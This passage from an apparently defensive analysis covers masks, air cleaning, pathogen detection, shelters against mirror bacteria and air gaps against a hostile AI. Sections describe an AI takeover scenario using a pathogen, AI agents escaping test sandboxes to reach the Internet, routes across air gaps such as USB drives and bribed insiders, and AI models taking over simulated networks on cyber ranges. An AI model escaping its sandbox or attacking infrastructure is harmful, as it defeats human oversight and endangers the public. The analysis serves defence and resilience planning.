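He thinks the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. They are meant to keep people alive and industry working until the medical countermeasures arrive. Essential workers would wear masks, and almost everyone else would stay at home.

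He compares five kinds of equipment, with the daily cost spread over six months of use:

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | below 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half mask | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows filtered air to the wearer | 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
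| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

Snyder-Beattie prefers the elastomeric mask. He says it can last 20 years in storage and that someone could wear it for six months without changing the filters. It costs no more than disposable N95s over those six months and protects better. At $50 each, 40 million would cost $2 billion. He also hopes to stockpile 30 million for less than $500 million, or about $17 each, which is slightly below the lowest price in his table. Some overseas manufacturers claim they can make them for under $5.

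Snyder-Beattie's protection factors are much higher than OSHA's, partly because of how people measure protection. OSHA requires a half mask to reach a factor of at least 100 in a fit test, in which the wearer moves and talks for a few minutes while an instrument compares the air inside and outside the mask. It then assumes a factor of only 10 in use, because masks leak more during a day's work than during a short test. His figure of 100 is realistic for a mask that fits well, but 10 is safer for planning, especially if millions of people first wear a respirator in an emergency, many of them with beards that break the seal.

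People also don't wear masks all the time, even in hospitals. In a trial of 2,862 American health workers that Lewis Radonovich and colleagues published in 2019, 89% of those given N95s said they wore them "always" or "sometimes" when they were supposed to. Influenza was about as common in that group as among those given surgical masks. In a Beijing trial that Raina MacIntyre and colleagues published in 2013, about 57% of staff told to wear N95s for the whole shift complied, compared with 82% of those told to wear them only in risky situations. The whole-shift group still had fewer respiratory illnesses.

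Snyder-Beattie expects people to be much more careful if infection means almost certain death. He told 80,000 Hours that COVID killed many people but was perhaps not deadly enough to make the public do whatever it took to stop it. The United States also had too few N95s in its national stockpile to cover essential workers. Both points are plausible, but they don't address a pathogen that looks mild at first. Even frightened people would also have to take off their masks to eat.

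### When two people wear masks

If an infected person wears a mask with a factor of 100, it lets out one hundredth of the particles they exhale. If the person they are talking to wears one too, it lets in one hundredth of what remains:

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The combined factor of 10,000 depends on both masks filtering the air that the infected person breathes out. Many elastomeric respirators have a valve that lets exhaled air escape unfiltered. If the infected person wears one of these, the combined factor could be little more than 100. The combined factor is also 100 if each mask is given OSHA's value of 10. If the contamination comes from soil or dust instead of a person, as it might with mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), only the mask of the person breathing it in helps.

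Breaks have an even larger effect. Suppose that two people share a room and each takes off a factor-100 mask for 5% of the time:

| When they take their masks off | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Never | 10,000 |
| Never at the same time | about 920 |
| At random | about 280 |
| Always together, for example at lunch | 20 |

Two people whose masks have a high protection factor, but who take them off to eat together, get less protection than two people whose masks have a factor of only 10 but who never take them off. Essential workers would do better to eat in separate rooms, or at least at different times. Most of them would also go home at night and sleep near people who aren't wearing masks. Masks at work can reduce spread between households, but a worker who catches the infection may still pass it on to their family.

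Snyder-Beattie thinks cutting exposure by a factor of 10,000 might be enough even against the most contagious pathogen theoretically possible. In a deliberately extreme example, an hour with an infected person exposes someone to 1,000 particles, any one of which can cause an infection. Two good masks cut the average to 0.1 particles and the chance of infection to about 10%. Over eight such hours, the chance rises to 55%. The masks would do much better against a less contagious pathogen. If it took a hundred times as many particles to infect someone, the chance over the same eight hours would be under 1%.

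### Cleaning the air in ordinary buildings

Since people have to take their masks off somewhere, they also need clean air indoors. Filters and ventilation work in the same way, by replacing contaminated air with clean air. If an infected person releases particles at a steady rate G, and the room receives a volume Q of clean air every hour, the concentration settles at roughly

$$C = \frac{G}{Q}$$

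Supplying a room with four times as much clean air cuts the particles in its air to a quarter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five air changes an hour, meaning enough clean air to fill the room five times. A room with 1.25 air changes an hour would get this fourfold reduction by meeting the target. A hundredfold reduction in the same room would take 125 air changes an hour, far more than an ordinary ventilation system or a few portable filters can deliver. Clean air also protects two people less when they talk face to face, because one can inhale the other's breath before it mixes with the air in the room.

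Far-ultraviolet lamps can disinfect the air in a room without moving it. Their light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five lamps in a room-sized chamber reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to an extra 184 air changes an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms that use them still need ventilation.

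There is much less evidence that ultraviolet lamps prevent infections. A 2025 randomised trial in Australian care homes tested an older type of ultraviolet lamp in shared areas. It found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested a modest benefit. Residents could still infect one another in places without lamps, so the trial can't show how well lamps in every room would work. It does show that lamps can be much less effective in a real home than in a test chamber.

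Snyder-Beattie is also interested in disinfecting air with glycol vapours. He told 80,000 Hours that there is enough propylene glycol, an ingredient of theatre fog, to treat the air above all US industrial floor space and in some homes. His written plan makes a similar claim for a related chemical, triethylene glycol. Experiments from the 1940s onwards found that such vapours kill many airborne bacteria and viruses, and in 2021 American regulators briefly allowed a triethylene glycol product in some states as an emergency measure against COVID. But the effect varies with humidity, and tough organisms such as bacterial spores resist chemicals that kill more fragile ones, whereas a filter catches both. The main advantage of vapour is speed, because fog machines are easier to install than new ventilation systems. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of how well the vapours work.

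### Buterin's estimate

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin suggested that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infection followed by quarantine could cut it threefold, and a boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

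Whether it would depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks only if R is below 1. Measles has an R of about 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, so Buterin's measures would have these effects:

| Cut in transmission | R if it starts at 12 | R if it starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
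| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An 18-fold cut in transmission is just enough to hold measles steady at the top of its range, where each case infects 18 other people. A 10-fold cut would leave R, the average number of people each case infects, between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would still spread. In a simple epidemic model, about 31% of the population catches the disease at an R of 1.2, and about 73% at an R of 1.8. Vaccination would help against measles itself, but nobody would be vaccinated against a new pathogen.

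The fourfold cut from cleaner air may also be too optimistic for a disease this contagious, because halving the particles doesn't always halve the infections. A standard model of airborne infection gives the chance of catching a disease as

$$P = 1 - e^{-d}$$

where d is the dose, in units that take account of how infectious the pathogen is. Someone who inhales a dose of 3 has a 95% chance of infection. Cutting the dose fourfold, to 0.75, only lowers the chance to 53%. At small doses, however, cutting the dose fourfold does cut infections by nearly as much.

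The other two factors depend on inventing new technology as well as installing it. A threefold cut from quarantine requires tests that find infected people within hours and enough places for them to isolate. The immune boost is even more speculative.

Gaps in coverage would do more damage still. Suppose that R starts at 15 and the measures cut 95% of transmission 18-fold, but leave the other 5% untouched because it happens in places without filters or among people who ignore the tests. R is then

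$$15 \times 0.05 + \frac{15 \times 0.95}{18} \approx 1.5$$

and the outbreak grows. With an R of 3, roughly that of the original strain of COVID, the same measures would bring it down to about 0.3. Buterin's case is therefore much stronger for a pathogen like COVID than for one like measles. His list also leaves out masks. If masks halved the transmission that remained after a 10-fold cut, even an R of 18 would fall to 0.9.

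Buterin admits that some of this is unrealistic on a short timeline, but he is writing about *AI 2027*, a scenario that already has cures for cancer and ageing. He argues that if one AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, another can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. He says this would work only if the hostile AI does not control local security forces, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. At least the last condition fails in *AI 2027*, because most people there trust the AI.

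He also sets a lower goal than stopping every pathogen, which is to make an attack likely to fail at least in part. An AI that already holds a powerful position might then decide not to risk it. Snyder-Beattie makes the same argument, but told 80,000 Hours that an AI might also gamble on a risky plan and follow the first attack with others.

### Pathogens that spread before anyone feels ill

People won't wear respirators for months to protect against a disease they don't know exists. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, partly because severe symptoms typically take eight to ten years to appear. An airborne pathogen with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone noticed. The attack in *AI 2027* works roughly this way.

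PCR, the usual test for a virus, detects a known genetic sequence. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before. The sample can be sewage or nasal swabs from many people, and the people who provide it don't need to feel ill.

Snyder-Beattie wants any new pathogen recognised at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If the number of people infected doubles every three days, he calculates, this means detecting it when about 0.1% of the population has been infected. Getting from 0.1% to 100% takes a thousandfold increase:

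$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 10 \times 3 = 30 \text{ days}$$

An outbreak that has infected 0.1% of the population and doubles every three days would take nine doublings, or 27 days, to reach half the population. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, which adds some time. Releasing the pathogen in several cities at once would make the outbreak reach 0.1% sooner but wouldn't shorten the time after that. It would also make quarantining a single city useless.

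Processing samples uses up part of the month. If a laboratory needs a week to collect, sequence and analyse a sample, the number of infections will grow fivefold in the meantime. To raise the alarm at 0.1%, it would need to find the pathogen in a sample taken when only 0.02% of people had been infected.

When only 0.02% of people are infected, a respiratory virus is extremely rare in sewage. Suppose one genetic fragment in ten million comes from the virus when 1% of people are infected. At 0.02%, it would be one in 500 million, and a laboratory that reads a billion fragments would find about two. The real ratio varies enormously between viruses and between sewage systems. Two fragments might be enough to identify a known virus, but they would reveal very little about an unknown one. Reading ten times as many fragments helps but costs more. Sampling noses also helps, because respiratory viruses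 are far more concentrated there.

Analysts also have to recognise which of the sequences they find are dangerous. The sequences of a spreading pathogen become more common from week to week, but so do those of an ordinary winter cold. Software can flag a familiar virus that contains foreign genes, but this is harder if the designer has avoided familiar sequences. Snyder-Beattie argues that AI should favour the defender here, since recognising a dangerous pathogen ought to be easier than creating one. That seems right if the defender has AI as good as the attacker's and samples in the right places.

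Existing programmes each cover part of the problem. SecureBio, the American non-profit behind the new analysis of the laboratory trial, is building a detection system for unknown pathogens and sequences sewage from several parts of the United States. The CDC takes voluntary nasal swabs from arriving air travellers and samples wastewater from aircraft. It has found new COVID variants this way, but it mostly looks for known viruses. St Thomas' Hospital in London can sequence samples from patients with severe respiratory infections within a day, and the British government announced in 2024 that it would extend the method to up to 30 hospitals. The method could quickly identify a new pneumonia, but not a pathogen that hasn't yet made anyone ill. None of these programmes has encountered an engineered pathogen, so estimates of how early they would detect one are based on models and known viruses.

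Officials then have to act quickly on the alarm. If it is raised when 0.1% of a country of 340 million is infected, 340,000 people already have the pathogen. Snyder-Beattie wants essential workers to have masks within 24 hours, by which time about 430,000 people would be infected. If officials instead spent two weeks confirming the result and arguing about what to do, 8.6 million people would be infected before the first masks were handed out. Masks could still protect the rest, but those 8.6 million would need treatment.

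## Could sealed shelters protect people if the air and soil were contaminated?

People can escape a pathogen that spreads only from person to person by keeping apart until it dies out. That doesn't work if the pathogen also lives in soil and dust, because wind carries dust into houses through gaps around windows and doors. Masks also protect people less, because they can't keep fields from being contaminated.

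Contaminated ground can stay dangerous for decades. In 1942 British scientists tested anthrax on Gruinard, a Scottish island of about two square kilometres. The government did not declare it safe until 1990, after crews had soaked the soil in formaldehyde. Anthrax mostly lies dormant in the ground, and shelter designers worry more about an organism that would multiply there and spread to other continents.

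### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Somebody would have to build it, because evolution works in small steps and couldn't reverse them all at once.

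A mirror bacterium growing alone in a laboratory would behave much like an ordinary one, but it would be dangerous in contact with other life. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and its reversed molecules wouldn't fit most immune receptors. The viruses that kill many ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

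*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) brought the danger of mirror bacteria to wide attention. The 38 scientists who wrote it, some of whom had once hoped to create such bacteria, could not rule out that one would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They thought the ability to build one was probably at least a decade away, and that nobody should do so. Hanks, the editor of The Debrief, quotes a warning from the longer technical report published with the paper that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria might reduce their numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm.

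The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Any date is uncertain because nobody has yet assembled a living organism, natural or mirror, from its separate ingredients, as Cooper and Sweere (2026) point out in *Microbial Primer*. AI could shorten the work, but according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), today's models are limited in what they can predict about mirror molecules because there is so little data to train them on.

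The scientists behind the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and that a government might want one as a weapon if it believed it could control it. Others might have peaceful reasons. At a symposium in Japan described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, one speaker discussed the new drugs and materials that mirror life could help to produce.

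Mirror bacteria would suit few attackers as a weapon. The half-billion-dollar cost is too high for a small group, and a state that released them would probably ruin its own farmland. An AI system that no longer needed people or crops would have much less to lose.

### How dangerous would they be?

Since no mirror bacteria exist, researchers can only study mirror molecules. Normally, receptors recognise bacteria that enter the body and trigger an immune response. Immune cells then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which launch a more specific response that includes antibodies. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to escape most of this process, because few receptors would recognise them and the body's enzymes couldn't cut up their proteins properly. They compare the result with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the process and kill 40%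 or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably impair more of the immune system than any one of these disorders does.

Some immune defences don't depend on handedness. For example, immune cells can attack bacteria with reactive forms of oxygen. Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, argues that such defences would still work, though perhaps more slowly. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that the outer coat of the anthrax bacterium contains reversed amino acids, and that a vaccine made with this material produced antibodies. They conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless", but they wouldn't want to rely on this kind of response for survival.

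Studies of mirror proteins are less encouraging. *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (Stamper, 2026) reports that most published experiments show weak immune responses or none. Ordinary amino acids may have contaminated some older samples, in which case the true response could be even weaker. *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life* (Wang, 2026) describes early work in which mice made antibodies against vaccine-like preparations of mirror protein fragments, but nobody has yet shown that these antibodies protect against anything.

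It is also unclear whether mirror bacteria could thrive outdoors. Much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere think they could grow slowly on nutrients that have no handedness, and that having few predators might make up for the poor diet. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop, lists as an open question whether they could survive in nature at all. One participant said significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Imperiale and Casadevall say undiscovered mirror microbes might already live on Earth, in which case other organisms may be able to cope with them, but they have no evidence for this idea.

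Much of this research comes from a small circle. Cooper helped write the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of the risk. The fund also requested the National Academies workshop and sponsored the session where Stamper and Wang spoke. Imperiale and Casadevall, who were not among the 38 authors, also conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. But IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* quotes Michael Kay, one of the 38, as saying that there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the danger.

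If mirror bacteria became established outdoors, people in shelters could not count on them disappearing. Cooper and Sweere describe environmental control as "close to hopeless". Some existing antibiotics should still kill mirror bacteria inside a patient, because the drug molecules have no handedness or the drugs contain both mirror-image forms. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, and bacteria that survived treatment could become resistant. A shelter would therefore have to protect people until scientists found a way for them to live outdoors again, which might take many years. Kalra and colleagues put prevention first and treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies".

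### Horn's calculation

Ulrik Horn, who used to work in wind energy and has started a company to sell shelters, looked for the cheapest room that could keep out mirror bacteria for a year. He designed an inflatable plastic tent that sits inside an existing building, with a fan that draws outside air through several filters in a row.

The number of organisms that reach the filters depends on how much air the people need. Horn assumes that a person breathes at most 20 cubic metres a day and doubles this to be safe, so four people need 160 cubic metres a day, or about 58,000 a year. He rounds this up to 10⁵. For the outside air he takes 10⁷ organisms per cubic metre, about the highest concentration that he found for dust storms. He then assumes that a single organism could kill everyone in the shelter, and accepts a 1% chance that one gets in during the year:

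$$10^5 \times 10^7 = 10^{12} \text{ organisms}, \qquad \frac{0.01}{10^{12}} = 10^{-14}$$

The filters may therefore let through only one organism in 10¹⁴, a 14-log reduction. One HEPA filter provides about 3.3 logs.

Horn's main evidence that filters can come close to this is a set of tests at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Cold War plants that handled plutonium had to release air containing radioactive dust, and they cleaned it with HEPA filters in series. Horn says the tests showed a reduction of 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. With his 10¹² organisms, this would not be enough:

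| Reduction | Organisms entering in a year | Chance that at least one enters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 logs (Horn's target) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 12 logs (Los Alamos average) | 1 | 63% |
| 10 logs (Los Alamos worst case) | 100 | almost 100% |

At the worst performance in the tests, one organism would enter about every four days. Horn expects more filters to raise the reduction to 14 logs or more, which is plausible but beyond what the tests measured.

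His air supply may also be too small. A resting person breathes out about 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. With 40 cubic metres of fresh air per person per day, carbon dioxide would build up to about 1.2% of the air, more than twice the 0.5% average that American regulators allow over a working day. Staying below 0.5% would take about 2.6 times as much air. The extra air would add only 0.4 logs to the target, but it would require a stronger fan and probably larger filters.

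Other assumptions are very cautious. The figure of 10⁷ is a count of all culturable microbes in an extreme dust storm, and mirror bacteria alone would have to be that common all year round. Cooper and Sweere note that handedness barely affects how well bacteria tolerate drying, so many mirror bacteria might die in the dust. Infecting a person might also take more than one bacterium. If the air held a thousandth as many organisms and only one in a thousand that entered caused an infection, the requirement would fall from 14 logs to 8, which three good filters could provide. But Horn points out that if plants died over large areas, soil would erode and dust storms would become more common.

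Snyder-Beattie's plan has a much lower target for ordinary buildings, 3 to 5 logs. He would like people to be able to convert a building within two weeks, perhaps using a furnace fan and filters improvised from household insulation. On Horn's assumptions, a room with 5 logs of protection would let in ten million organisms a year. The two targets differ by a factor of at least a billion, largely because nobody knows how many mirror bacteria would be in the air or how many it takes to cause an infection.

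### Filters in series

When air passes through several filters, their protection factors multiply. Four filters with a factor of 2,000 each give 13.2 logs of protection, and five give 16.5. Most bacteria are somewhat larger than the particles that get through most easily, so the filters may protect against bacteria better than this.

Leaks reduce the benefit, but much less than they would with a single filter. If 1% of the air slips around one of five filters, the other four still catch most of the contaminants in that air, and the total falls only to about 15 logs. If the same fault affects all five, it falls to about 10. A badly designed seal or a poor batch of filters could therefore defeat a system that appears to have a large safety margin.

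Horn puts the filter duct inside the tent, with the fan at the inner end. The fan sucks air through the duct, which keeps the pressure there lower than in the room, so if the duct wall cracks, clean air from the room leaks in. In an online debate with Horn, a critic pointed out that this doesn't stop dirty air from slipping between a filter and its frame. Gluing the filters in place would close that gap, but then replacing a filter would mean replacing the whole unit. Horn prefers commercial housings that the manufacturer has tested for leaks, but concedes that these might be hard to get in a crisis.

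### Wind, holes and power cuts

The higher pressure inside the tent is supposed to keep particles from entering through small holes. Horn calculated that a particle has practically no chance of drifting inward against the outward airflow through a hole half a millimetre wide and two millimetres long. A professor of cleanroom engineering told him that this was impossible. But Horn found no experiments that tested this at the level of protection he needs, and his calculation doesn't fully account for turbulence.

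Wind is a more obvious danger. A gust of about 13 metres per second (46 kilometres an hour) can press on a wall with 100 pascals, which may be more than the pressure difference that keeps the tent inflated. Outside air could then enter through a hole, so the tent has to stand inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

The critic also asked what would happen if the plastic tore or the power failed. Horn replied that small tears don't spread in the fabrics used for inflatable hotels, and that the shelter would have backup power and simple manual controls. These measures are sensible, but the 1% standard leaves little room for accidents, because at 10⁷ organisms per cubic metre, a litre of outside air contains 10,000 organisms.

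### Going outside

Horn estimates that someone who spends only one hour outside would need a 7-log reduction, but by the 1% standard he uses for the shelter, the figure should be about 9 logs. A person who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day inhales about 0.8 cubic metres in an hour, which would contain roughly 8 million organisms. With 7 logs of protection, 0.8 of an organism would get through on average, and the chance of inhaling at least one would be about 56%.

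The best suits Horn found have a protection factor of a little over 50,000, or 4.7 logs. Someone wearing one for an hour in his worst-case air would breathe in about 170 organisms. The suit would meet the 1% standard only if the air held no more than about 600 organisms per cubic metre. That could well be true on a calm, damp day, since ordinary outdoor air often contains only a few hundred culturable bacteria of all kinds per cubic metre. But someone who took a 1% risk every week would have about a 40% chance of breathing in at least one organism over a year.

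People returning to the shelter also have to avoid bringing contamination in. An airlock, a small chamber between two doors, lets them wait while clean air replaces the outside air. If the chamber holds 3 cubic metres of air containing 30 million organisms, about 22 complete air changes would reduce that number to an average of 0.01. Mud on boots is much harder to deal with, because flushing the air doesn't remove it and a gram of soil can hold a billion bacteria.

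Horn hopes to borrow a method from laboratories that raise germ-free mice, which pass supplies through sterile tunnels filled with hydrogen peroxide vapour. A vehicle carrying a small shelter could dock with such a tunnel, so its passengers would have little contact with the outside. The critic doubted that the vapour would penetrate dirt on a suit, and expected people to need another cleaning step first.

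### Water

In the worst case, water could be more contaminated than air. Horn gives a figure of 10⁸ organisms per millilitre for water just downstream of sewage or rotting carcasses. Four people each drinking three litres a day would drink about 4,400 litres in a year, containing more than 10¹⁴ organisms. Meeting the 1% standard would take a reduction of between 16 and 17 logs (factors of ten), and Horn is confident of only 10 from heat.

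Heat can probably do much better than that, since each further minute of heating kills the same proportion of the remaining bacteria. Mirror proteins also unravel at the same temperature as ordinary ones. But it is hard to make sure that every drop gets hot enough and that nothing contaminates the water afterwards. Horn would rather pump water from a deep aquifer that surface water takes more than a century to reach. That limits where people could build a shelter, unless someone delivers the water.

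### What it costs

Horn adds up the materials, in dollars, as follows:

$$3{,}900 + 10{,}300 + 4{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 12{,}000 + (6 \times 1{,}200) + 2{,}000 + 5{,}000 = 46{,}400$$

The sum covers the shelter, power and food supplies, and equipment for going outside. It comes to about $7,700 per person for six people. But the filter calculation is for four people. Only one of the eight items depends on the number of occupants, so the total for four would be $44,000, or $11,000 per person. Six people would also need 50% more air, which would raise the yearly chance of contamination from 1% to about 1.5%.

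The sum leaves out labour, design, factory overheads and profit. Horn argues that in an emergency the occupants might assemble the shelters themselves. The sum also assumes that they already have a suitable building for the tent. If the danger lasted several years, they would need more food and spare parts, and perhaps replacement tents.

### Testing a shelter

Horn has built an inflatable shelter, and people have been inside it, but he says the particle and leak tests still have to be done. He bases his argument that it would keep out mirror bacteria on evidence from Los Alamos, experience with cleanrooms and his own calculations.

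Horn's critic doubted that anyone could test such a shelter, because people are already covered in bacteria and nobody could notice one more. Horn answered that testers could use harmless particles of the right size, since filters treat them the same way as bacteria. This is right, but a 14-log reduction means that only one particle in 10¹⁴ gets through, so a tester would have to send about 10¹⁴ particles at the filters to see even one. On Horn's assumptions, the shelter would take a hundred years to face that many. Using air with a thousand times as many particles would shorten the test to about five weeks. Testing each filter alone and multiplying the results would be quicker, but it could miss a leak that bypasses all of them.

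A factory would also have to check every shelter it made. Horn proposes smoke tests for leaks, along with pressure and filter tests, but accepts that quality would be harder to maintain in a hurry. He would consider it a success if 70% of the shelters worked, comparing them to lifeboats, which don't save everyone in every accident. The critic replied that the 70% figure means little unless Horn also says how long the shelters would work. If 30% of the working shelters failed each year, only 17% would be left after five years. At the 1% yearly risk in Horn's calculation, 95% would be left.

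### People who have lived in sterile enclosures

David Vetter, an American boy born in 1971 with almost no working immune system, lived in sterile plastic enclosures for 12 years. Hospital staff filtered his air and sterilised his food, water, clothes and toys before passing them in. NASA made him a suit so he could go outside, but he wore it only a few times. He died in 1984 after doctors gave him some of his sister's bone marrow, which carried an undetected virus.

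His case shows that filtered air and a plastic barrier can keep a very vulnerable person alive for years. But his enclosure had far less to filter out than Horn's shelter would, because indoor air normally holds hundreds of bacteria per cubic metre, not ten million. He also had a hospital and a large staff outside to prepare whatever he needed. The virus that led to his death came through medical treatment, not the air filter.

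Armies' "collective protection" equipment is closer to what people would need in a contaminated countryside. Many tanks and armoured vehicles have filters and fans that keep contaminated air out, and some units carry filtered tents where soldiers can take off their masks. This equipment mainly lets soldiers work for hours or days until they can leave the area or clean up. It doesn't have to stop every particle, because soldiers can tolerate a small amount of a chemical weapon and doctors can treat many infections.

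Germ-free mice are a better test of long-term sterility. Laboratories have bred them for many generations in plastic enclosures that use the same combination of filtered air, higher pressure and sterile transfers. Bacteria still get in sometimes, often through torn gloves or badly sterilised supplies. The laboratory can then destroy the colony and start again.

### Hostile airborne nanotechnology

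Filters might not be enough against hostile nanotechnology, but this is speculation, because nobody has built microscopic flying machines that can attack anything. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes a scenario in which billions of insect-sized drones act together, but an intact air filter would stop those. Smaller machines might be more dangerous. A filter works on dust because dust sticks to the fibres it touches, whereas a machine might free itself and crawl on, or cut through a seal. Once one had made a hole, others could follow, so engineers could no longer assume that each particle had a tiny, independent chance of getting through. Machines that small would carry very little energy and would struggle against the wind, so they may never be practical weapons. The Foresight Institute's proposed defence, which nobody has built either, is an "active shield",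 a network of sensors and machines that would fight hostile replicators at their own scale, much as white blood cells fight germs.

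## Does disconnecting computers from networks keep an AI attacker out?

Shelters need electricity and water, and computers run most power stations and waterworks. Computers may also control the fans in large shelters. The last step of Monroe's plan was to protect these computers with air gaps.

An air gap stops attackers from working remotely. Hacking involves a lot of trial and error. Attackers send something to a computer, study the response and try something else, which they can't do if the computer has no connection. AI agents, which are models that use software tools and act without step-by-step instructions, can repeat this cycle faster and more cheaply than people. But they usually run in distant data centres, so they need the connection too. An attacker could try to smuggle a copy of a model into the isolated network, but the strongest models that anyone can download need hundreds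 of gigabytes of memory, far more than the small computers that control pumps and valves have.

Air gaps leave several other ways in:

- removable media, such as the USB drives that staff use to install updates and copy records;
- laptops that maintenance engineers connect to one site after another;
- suppliers, whose software may contain malicious code before it reaches the customer;
- insiders, whom an attacker may bribe, threaten or deceive;
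- equipment that somebody has tampered with before delivery.

Even rare failures add up. Suppose that staff at a waterworks carry 20 drives or laptops across the gap each week, and that one crossing in 10,000 brings in malicious code that works. The chance of an infection within a year is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1040} \approx 10\%$$

In a country with 500 such waterworks, about 50 would be infected each year, or about five if staff made only two crossings a week. An air gap therefore protects best when the system behind it rarely needs anything from outside.

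Operators sometimes describe a network as isolated when it only has a filter. A firewall passes some traffic between two networks and blocks the rest, so a mistake in its rules can let an attacker through. A virtual network uses only settings to separate groups of computers that share cables and switches. A sandbox is software that restricts what a program can do, including whether it can use the Internet. Under the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published with American and other agencies, a physically isolated system can't share any active equipment with other networks. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes AI agents that reached the Internet from test environments in 2026. Those agents got past software restrictions or used connections that somebody had left open, so they don't show that AI can cross an air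 gap.

Some plants use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office without accepting commands in return. A data diode protects against remote attackers nearly as well as an air gap, as long as nobody installs a second connection for convenience.

### Two attacks that crossed the gap

The best-known attack on an isolated industrial system is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The plant's control system had no Internet connection, and investigators think the program arrived on a USB drive, perhaps after infecting the plant's contractors. It changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute the attack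 to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

Stuxnet's designers couldn't control it once it was inside the plant, so they had to build in its instructions beforehand, which required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Industroyer 2, a later program that attackers aimed at a Ukrainian substation in 2022, contained exact values for that substation, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025). AI could make such custom programs easier to write, but an attacker would still need information about the target. A utility that isolates its control system but leaves the engineering drawings on an office computer makes that information easier to get.

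In 2024 the security company ESET reported a more recent case, in which a group called GoldenJackal stole data from isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and at a European government organisation. The group infected computers that had Internet access and waited for people to move USB drives between these and the isolated ones. The drives carried malicious programs to the isolated computers and brought stolen files out. The activity at the European organisation lasted from 2022 to 2024.

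ESET reviewed 17 sets of tools that attackers had built to cross air gaps and found that all of them used USB drives. Strict control of removable media would therefore block the best-documented route. But investigators may find infected drives more easily than tampered chips, so the record probably understates how often attackers use other routes.

Researchers have also shown that an infected computer can leak data across an air gap through sound, light, heat or radio emissions. These methods are slow, work over short distances and require somebody to infect the computer first. They threaten the secrecy of data much more than the operation of equipment such as water pumps.

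### How well AI models break into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted route in.

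| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

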